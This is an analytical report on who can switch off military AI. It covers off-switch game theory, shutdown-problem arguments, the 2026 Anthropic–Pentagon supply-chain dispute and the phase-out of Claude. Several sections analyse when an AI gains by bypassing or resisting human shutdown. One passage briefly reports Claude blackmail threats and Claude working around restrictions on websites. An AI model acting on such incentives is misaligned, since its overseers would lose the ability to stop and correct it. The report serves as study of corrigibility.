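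### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI for which a human's "no" is useful information, rather than only an obstacle as in the drone story. The AI aims to benefit a human but is uncertain what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

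Suppose an AI that plans supply routes could move a convoy to a faster road. There is a 70% chance that the commander would welcome the change, making it worth +10, and a 30% chance that the commander has a good reason to avoid that road, making it worth -20.

| The AI's choice | Good action (70%) | Bad action (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | -20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
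| Defer to a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a human who errs at rate *e* | 10 × (1 - *e*) | -20 × *e* | 7 - 13*e* |

Deferring to a faultless human is worth 7 because the human allows every good action and stops every bad one. A human who errs at rate *e* blocks that share of good actions, which lowers the average value by 7*e* (0.7 × 10 × *e*), and allows that share of bad ones, which lowers it by another 6*e* (0.3 × 20 × *e*). Deferring is then worth 7 - 13*e*, and acting is worth 1, so deferring is better when the error rate is below 6/13, or about 0.46.

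As a rough guide, the West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft test were wrong 23% of the time in practice. At that error rate, deferring would be worth about 4. The civilians were wrong 48% of the time, and at that rate deferring would be worth about 0.8, slightly less than acting.

As the AI becomes more confident, the rate of human error at which it should still defer falls quickly. If the chance that the action is good rises from 70% to 95%, deferring is better only when the human errs less than about 10% of the time. At 99%, the limit is about 2%. An AI that is completely certain has nothing to learn from the human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is then optimal only if the human never errs. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous even in an AI with the right goal, but an AI that is unsure about everything is of little use.

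Of the two kinds of human error, only needless refusals can make deferring worth less to the AI than acting. If a commander with automation bias approves everything, deferring is worth 1, the same as acting, so the AI gains nothing by bypassing the commander. But deferring to a commander who approves everything provides no safeguard.

The flat error rate is a simplification. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses it too, giving the human a fixed probability of acting rationally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That assumption suits many everyday decisions better than combat, where high stakes often come with haste and fear, as they did for the crew of the *Vincennes*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the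 AI's choice for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error.

### Objections to the game

The reassuring result holds only if the AI actually aims to benefit the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that nobody has worked out how to build such an AI, and proposes a method meant to make any goal corrigible.

Even a small programming mistake can undo the result. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which there is a 10% chance that the AI's goal contains a sign error, and half of the faulty systems cause a loss of 50 points whatever the human tells them. The average loss is 2.5 points, more than the human can gain from the systems that work. If the designers hard-code the AI to obey a stop command, the human can instead expect to gain 0.9 points. Hard-coding fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey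 concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", which seems right, since people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers got something wrong.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an AI might not defer to people. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn their actual preferences.

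The objection that matters most for military use concerns what each side knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an AI with private information can do better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational human, even though both want the same outcome. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has code that works on just one of them, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

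| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | -5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | -1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code but can't tell the human which code it has, the human does best by approving only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, because the worst result of running old code is harmless.

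Software that combines feeds from many sensors will nearly always hold information that its operator lacks. The best remedy is to pass that information on, since Garber and colleagues prove that an AI which can communicate everything it has observed can leave the whole decision to a rational human. But in some cases, giving the human more but still incomplete information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, makes the AI's best policy less deferential.

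The game also assumes that the AI loses nothing by asking. If the delay reduced the payoff from asking by 3 points in the convoy example, the highest tolerable error rate would fall from 0.46 to 0.23. If it reduced the payoff by more than 6, the AI would do better to act than to ask even a faultless commander. A ship's defences could easily be in that position with a missile 20 seconds away.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses some of this by proving that a small set of goals is sufficient for corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. But Carey's objection still applies, because a proof about the intended goals does not cover a mistake in programming them.

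### How far does the general argument go?

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that such theorems leave out the request to stop. Thorstad argues that this request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and that an AI with any regard for human wishes would take it into account, much as Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to.

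Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI might resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe for all humanity, which he argues depends on strong extra assumptions about an AI's goals. His argument offers commanders only limited reassurance, because even one strike that goes ahead after an order to abort would be serious.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an AI's incentive to resist shutdown depends on whether it treats its goal as settled. If it does, and its calculations give no value to correction, a human veto can only lower its expected success. If it is genuinely uncertain about its goal, it has an incentive to preserve the veto, as in the off-switch game. Clark also argues that a benevolent goal does not guarantee that an AI will accept a veto, because an AI that values human welfare has a reason not to hurt people but may still gain from making a veto less likely. He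 accepts that his argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength, and that it is an open question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as a loss.

Proposed fixes can reduce performance. One approach, which builds on Thornley's work, is to train an AI to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, so that it has no reason to prolong its operation. Thorstad objects that such an AI would be as likely to choose a two-step run as a five-step run, however much more it could achieve in five. A surveillance drone built on this principle might return early half the time. The armed forces could reasonably refuse to accept that loss of performance in a system that shows no sign of resisting shutdown.

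### Which military systems does this reach?

The argument applies only to a system that compares possible futures and can represent its own shutdown in some of them. Soares and colleagues say that simpler agents can easily be made to stop at the press of a button, and that problems arise only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider ways to avoid being stopped.

Most fielded systems fall well short of that. Phalanx calculates the paths of incoming objects, and that calculation doesn't include the gun's own power supply. Maven's computer-vision models draw boxes around objects in images, and would do so in the same way if an administrator were about to delete them. Nobody can stop a Harpy after launch, but only because its designers provided no way to do it. The drones that flew off after losing contact in Maryland and Arizona had faults or gaps in their failsafes,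 so those accidents aren't evidence of disobedience.

Controllers that learn by trial and error are a harder case. If every stop during training prevents a drone's neural network from adding to its score, the network could learn habits that make stops less likely, even without any representation of what a stop is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that certain learning methods avoid this if interruptions are not too frequent. Anyone buying such a controller should ask how its training handled interruptions.

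Agents built on large language models differ from all of these. They work through a task in many steps and act through other software, for example by sending messages or running programs. Their training text contains many descriptions of people switching machines off, so a message about an agent's own replacement can affect its plan. Their goals emerge from training and current instructions rather than from a written score, so the mathematics of the off-switch game applies to them only loosely.

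Some of the system's behaviour may be closer to imitation than to calculation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's view that self-preserving behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that in most cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Getting past a restriction to finish a task is different from resisting shutdown, but the supply robot's reasoning could lead to either. A refusal that a supplier builds into a model differs from both because it keeps the model from starting a task.

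How much this matters in a headquarters depends largely on what the model can do. A model that only answers analysts' questions has little opportunity to affect its own shutdown, while one that can issue orders, change software settings or direct other agents has much more. It is safest to put the stop mechanism where the model cannot alter it, as OpenAI does when the computers that run a model reject further requests. If Thorstad is right, giving a model a clear reason for stopping may also help, but the stop should work even if the explanation has no effect.

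## Who is able to switch the system off?

A stop mechanism that the model cannot alter still needs someone to control it. In the headquarters example, the commander can cancel a strike, and the ministry can order every unit to remove the software. The company that supplies the software may also be able to stop it, as may an ally whose satellites or networks the force relies on. A commander can plan for the ministry's orders, but may learn of a supplier's or an ally's decision only when the service stops.

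### How an outsider can stop a system

A supplier or an ally can stop a system, or part of it, in four main ways.

| Means | Effect on a system already in use |
|---|---|
| Remote disabling | The whole service stops, often within seconds or minutes |
| Withheld updates or service | Installed software keeps running but ages, while a live feed such as satellite imagery stops at once |
| Refusals trained into a model | The model declines certain tasks from the day it goes into service and does the rest |
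| Contract terms | Nothing changes technically, but a user who breaks the terms risks losing the contract |

Where the software runs largely determines which of these means an outsider has. If a model runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier can cut off a customer much as OpenAI's Control Room cuts off a research job. If it runs on a closed military network, the supplier may be unable to reach it, leaving only the slower means. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department was largely about which of these means the company actually had.

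### The two restrictions

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. It separates the facts both sides accept from those they contest. The Department had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

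For a long time the Department did not treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, one of the Department's AI platforms. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

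*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains the company's objections to autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. That objection could lapse as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life, so it would take new legislation to meet this objection.

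The Department held that elected officials and the commanders under them decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier should have no say. When Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

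Amodei called these two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They are less contradictory than he suggested, because a force that depends heavily on a product is vulnerable if someone else can withhold it. Still, a ministry that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it.

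Anthropic refused on 26 February. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Hegseth signed two letters on 3 March, each formally designating the company a supply-chain risk under a different law. Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so the case split in two.

### The fear of an "operational veto"

The Department set out its reasoning in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its technology chief. He argued that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. He also warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

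Michael later pointed to two episodes. The first was a negotiating meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, described this as an offer to make exceptions. But a commander with 20 seconds to act could not use that offer, so Michael had reason to object.

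In the second episode, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about its use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the later appeal ruling, connects this with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

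Anthropic answered the fear that it could suddenly disable Claude with a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business. He stated that the company only hands over the model and that, once Claude is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users type. The deployed model never changes by itself. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers would test before approving. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores users' prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

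The two restrictions therefore existed only on paper. Anthropic could neither enforce them through the software nor check whether the Department was complying.

The government produced no evidence against this account. By the time of the ruling it had largely abandoned the claim of a back door, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That settles whether Anthropic could remotely disable models already on the Department's networks, but the company could still decline to supply a new version, or train it to refuse tasks that the old version performed.

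### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August 2026 Lin set aside the designation made under section 3252, a procurement law that protects national security systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacking, and found nothing linking Anthropic's open insistence on two contract terms to a plan to sabotage its own product. She observed that many suppliers could hide a harmful function in an update if they wanted to, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued its case in public.

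She also found that the Department had broken the law's procedural rules. The Secretary must determine that no less intrusive measure would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The record contained that determination but no discussion of alternatives. The most obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with that.

On the constitutional claims, Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close here" on contract language. She rejected a separate claim that the President had exceeded his powers.

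The ruling does not oblige the Department to use Claude, since Lin accepted that it can choose any supplier. She also ruled against Hegseth's wider order of 27 February, which required every military contractor to stop all business with Anthropic. The government had already conceded that no statute authorised that order.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes that definition as covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny" its function.

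Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" and "deny" their ordinary dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a trade association that had backed Anthropic, quotes the definitions they chose. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does both, so built-in refusals can count as a supply-chain risk even if the supplier is open about them and has good reasons. The majority accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions", but held that whether a company meets the definition of a supply-chain risk depends on what it does, not why.

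The majority had some evidence that refusals matter in practice. It noted that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions in Claude, and that these had stopped tasks for government users more than once. The San Francisco order describes one such incident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov was a different model, so the incident is weak evidence about what the Department would have experienced.

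Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This is the strongest part of the opinion, because a force that wants current technology has to keep going back to the supplier, even if a closed network protects the model it already has. The Department's own tests would catch many unwanted changes, but Katsas and Rao did not think the Department had to examine every possible use of Claude before making what they called "a clean break".

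Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate", the last term in a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", should take its meaning from the other terms. It would then cover only subversive acts carried out by deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, she had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that Congress's description of the threats it had in mind does not fit the majority's dictionary reading.

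| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Was a chance to respond afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The two courts disagree less about refusals than the results suggest. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Katsas's reasoning, reproduced at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Department kept expanding the relationship until the company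 refused the contract term. That is good evidence that the refusal triggered the government's action. But Michael's memorandum also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that raised the company's risk level, which is hard to explain if the dispute was only about a contract.

The majority is right that a supplier's motive does not matter to a commander, because a refusal stops the work either way. Secrecy, however, makes a large practical difference. Planners who know that a model will refuse a task can give it to people or another system, but if nobody has told them, they find out during the operation. The majority's definition covers both disclosed and undisclosed refusals, and it could apply to any supplier whose model declines some requests, as all the leading models do. The Secretary would then mostly decide which of these suppliers get the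 label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime the 2018-act designation remains in force, so the Department can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

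### What rival suppliers accepted

Other suppliers accepted the contract language that Anthropic refused. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 required "any lawful use" wording in every Department contract for AI services, so the later agreements differ mainly in their other terms. The full contracts are not public, and what is known about them comes from company statements and press reports.

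OpenAI announced its agreement with the Department within hours of the Department's break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the Department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. If the Department relaxed the directive, the restriction could weaken too. A few days later OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

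OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety software, and involve staff with security clearances. If those terms work as described, OpenAI gave up the contractual veto that Anthropic wanted but may have kept more technical power to refuse a request than Anthropic ever had. On the day Anthropic lost the business, Amodei dismissed its competitor's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal message that later leaked.

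xAI, now SpaceXAI, reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, and Google reportedly did something similar in April. According to press accounts, Google's contract states that the system is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it also denies Google any right to veto lawful operations. Because Google has no right to act on the statement of intent, the statement barely restricts how the system is used.

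None of this wording determines whether a supplier can physically cut off a service, as Musk's satellite company, SpaceX, showed in Ukraine.

### Three cut-offs

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications in 2022. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Elon Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least a hundred terminals lost their connection. Ukrainian sources told Reuters that troops lost contact, surveillance drones stopped sending pictures, and artillery units had trouble aiming. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav failed as a result.

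SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong. The evidence for the outage is fairly good, but far fewer accounts describe its effect on the battle, and Ukraine recaptured Beryslav within weeks anyway. People often confuse this episode with another in which Musk declined to switch on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian naval drone attack. Unlike declining to extend a service, cutting off one already in use deprives troops of something their plan relied on.

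An ally may be able to switch off a service that another country uses. In March 2025, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week and suspended Ukrainian users' access to a US government service that supplies commercial satellite images. Maxar, a satellite company whose images the service carried, confirmed the suspension. The US government had made the decision, so Ukraine could not have prevented it by negotiating better terms with Maxar. The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia.

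During the same days, Russian forces recaptured much of the territory that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Russia had already been threatening the supply roads into the area before the pause began, so although some Ukrainians blamed the pause, the timing alone cannot show how much difference the missing intelligence made.

The clearest case of a supplier enforcing its own terms against a military customer came in September 2025, when Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In August, the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft examined its own business records, without opening the customer's data, and found evidence that supported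 parts of the report. It continued its other work with the ministry.

The effect seems to have been small. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers soon after the August article, and Israeli officials said the decision did no operational damage. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the unit had several weeks' warning and could choose from other cloud companies. The surveillance may have continued elsewhere.

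The three cases suggest that a cut-off does the most harm, and gives the outsider the most influence, when it is sudden and the user has no fallback. A cut-off with ample warning is much safer for the troops but less likely to stop the conduct the supplier objects to.

### A safeguard or a veto?

The first argument for supplier limits is that suppliers know their systems. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, and in January Amodei told the Department that the proposed limits came from understanding how these models fail, not from second-guessing military operations. A ministry under pressure to field new technology has reasons to discount such warnings. Limits can also protect people whom the law does not yet protect well, as Amodei argued about surveillance. Microsoft acted when nobody inside its customer's government had publicly objected.

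Those who want only the state to be able to switch a system off reply that a company answers to its owners, and that voters cannot remove its chief executive as they can a President. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. After an early government win in that court in April, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. If Reuters was right about Starlink, one businessman's decision disrupted an army in the middle of an offensive, which is hard to defend as a safeguard whatever his reasons were.

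A supplier's switch leads to more needless stops, as does any second switch that can stop a system on its own. The supplier also usually knows less than the commander about the harm a stop would do at that moment.

Supplier limits also offer weaker protection than their defenders hope. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, and Microsoft learned what Unit 8200 was doing from journalists. A ministry can also replace a reluctant supplier with a more willing one, as the Department did, and continue the use that the first supplier refused to allow. Limits would be more durable if all the leading suppliers insisted on the same ones, but the other companies' agreements make that look unlikely.

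The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, and neither defended a company's right to turn off a model in the middle of a battle. Amodei acknowledged that the Department makes military decisions and offered to keep Claude running during a transition to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In court, the two sides disputed whether a company that refuses a contract term may also lose its place in other contractors' defence work and carry a supply-risk label meant for saboteurs.

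A sensible division would give the armed forces sole control of the switch during operations, which is already the aim of the June 2026 presidential memorandum. Suppliers could still refuse a sale, or end a service after giving the customer enough notice to replace it. They would have to disclose every task a model has been trained to refuse, so that commanders could plan around those refusals. Congress would set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This arrangement would offer little protection if Congress did nothing and the ministry itself misused the system.

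An allied force that depends on foreign technology can prevent a model from being disabled remotely by running it on its own closed network. This does not end the dependence, because the force will still need the next version of the model and a continuing supply of new satellite images.

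## What happens when a programme is switched off while people depend on it?

A government can order its armed forces to stop using a model even if no supplier can disable it. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Secretary Hegseth gave the Department six months to stop using Claude, and by early October it had stopped. Most public information about those months comes from leaked memos, anonymous staff and a few remarks by officials. Even so, this is the best-documented case of an armed force giving up AI software that its staff used every day.

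### An order with a moving deadline

Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, followed the announcement with a memo dated 6 March that gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system and network, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had to stop using them on defence work by the same deadline. Davies warned that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the Department's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter".

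Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that officials were to start with the systems behind critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Units could ask to keep Claude after the deadline, but only Davies could approve this, and only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". The work had to be mission-critical, with no viable alternative, and the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper he expected a "flurry of waiver requests". The Department does not appear to have published how many requests it received or granted.

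On 2 April Davies signed a second memo, which restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes it as almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

| Date | Order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies's first memo (180 days) | 2 September |
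| 2 April | Davies's second memo (180 days) | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors | 1 September |

The order was slow to reach some contractors. The Air Force did not issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September, so that the laboratory would have four weeks for paperwork. Some contractors had heard earlier, but one that first learned of the deadline from this notice had already lost 98 of the 180 days. It had 23 days to search its software for the products and another 31 to remove them.

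### Claude during the Iran war

The US military used Claude in its attack on Iran within hours of the ban, according to Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026), and was reportedly still using it on 4 March. A source told CBS News that the military mainly used Claude to summarise large volumes of intelligence reports and find patterns in them faster than an analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day.

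The strikes lasted 38 days and the earliest deadline fell in late August, so no order forced targeting staff to give up Claude during the campaign. Neither side wanted that. Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports Amodei saying it was a priority that troops should not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations". The case therefore offers no evidence about the most dangerous kind of shutdown, in which a headquarters loses a model overnight during combat.

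Staff in other offices noticed the loss within weeks. In a Reuters story carried by Air Force Times in March, one official said staff were now using Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude had handled. Developers lost Claude Code, which many of them had used to write software. The official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

Others complied as slowly as they could. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

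### Did the change go well?

Emil Michael told journalists on 10 September that the transition away from Anthropic had "been great" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said about 90% of the work had moved to other models, all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either.

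The staff and contractors who spoke to Reuters in March had expected much worse. One contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The Department seems to have moved most of the work in little more than six months, so Saunders's estimate was too long for this case. He may have been describing the normal procedure, and the Department was in a hurry. It isn't publicly known whether officials did the same checks faster or did fewer of them.

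Michael's 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If he meant systems, the last tenth could include the most difficult ones. His "months ago" is a little surprising too, because on 8 June Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described the Department as still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, though Maven could have switched over soon afterwards.

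According to the Korean news site inews24, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products (*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026). The site says this was about two months later than the original target of late August, because so many systems contained Claude, but the dates suggest a delay closer to five weeks. The Department roughly met its revised deadline of 29 September.

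Michael and the unhappy staff may both be right, since they spoke six months apart. In March, people were comparing a tool they knew well with replacements they had hardly tried. By September, Maven's users were comparing the latest ChatGPT with a version of Claude that had presumably not been updated since the spring. Michael led the negotiations that failed, so he has a reason to present the result favourably, and people who have spent months mastering a tool have a reason to defend it. Neither side offered a measurement, such as how many reports an analyst could process a day before and after the change.

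One complaint from September is probably weaker evidence against Michael than it sounds. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Department's unclassified AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Those limits would slow people down whichever company's model they used. The platform already offered Google's Gemini, and Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

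Michael's strongest argument is that the Department was wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. The best model changes every few months, so a force tied to one supplier will sometimes be stuck with a worse product even without a dispute. A senior official who sympathised with the frustrated developers agreed that they should not depend on one tool. But having several models inside Maven protects the force only against the loss of a model. If Maven itself failed, or Palantir and the Department fell out, Maven's users would lose access to all the models at once.

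### Lost capacity and lost workflows

The most obvious harm is that people get less done. With Maven's help, about 20 soldiers matched the work of a 2,000-person targeting cell, which they could not have done by hand. Claude was only one part of Maven, so removing it was a much smaller loss, but even a smaller loss can cause a long delay.

Suppose the intelligence cell in the headquarters example receives 100 files a day, and can finish all of them with AI but only 20 by hand. After ten days without the software, 800 files are waiting. If the replacement can handle 120 a day, the cell can clear only 20 old files a day and needs another 40 days to catch up. In practice, much of the backlog would be out of date and the cell would discard it. The greater danger is that the commander keeps asking for 100 files a day, and the analysts supply them by doing a fifth of the checking on each one.

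Users also lose whatever they have built on top of the model. *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, cites a source close to Palantir who said that swapping one model for another is simple, and reports that the swap itself takes minutes. Rebuilding everything around the model takes much longer. Maven contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, and Air Force Times quotes a source who expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere stood to lose agents they had made to sift through data.

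Such workflows often work with only one model. If a prompt reliably gets a table from Claude but a paragraph from its replacement, the next program in the chain may be unable to read the result. The most enthusiastic adopters suffer most, which explains an IT contractor's complaint that the ban came just after staff "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some of those operators may be slower to put effort into the next tool.

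### Dependencies nobody listed

An organisation can't safely remove a product until it knows where the product is. Software companies build on each other's services, so a user may not know that an application sends its questions to Claude. Breaking Defense points out that even compiling an accurate inventory can be complex for a contractor. Turner said it is also difficult to prove that a company's software contains no open-source code that Anthropic wrote.

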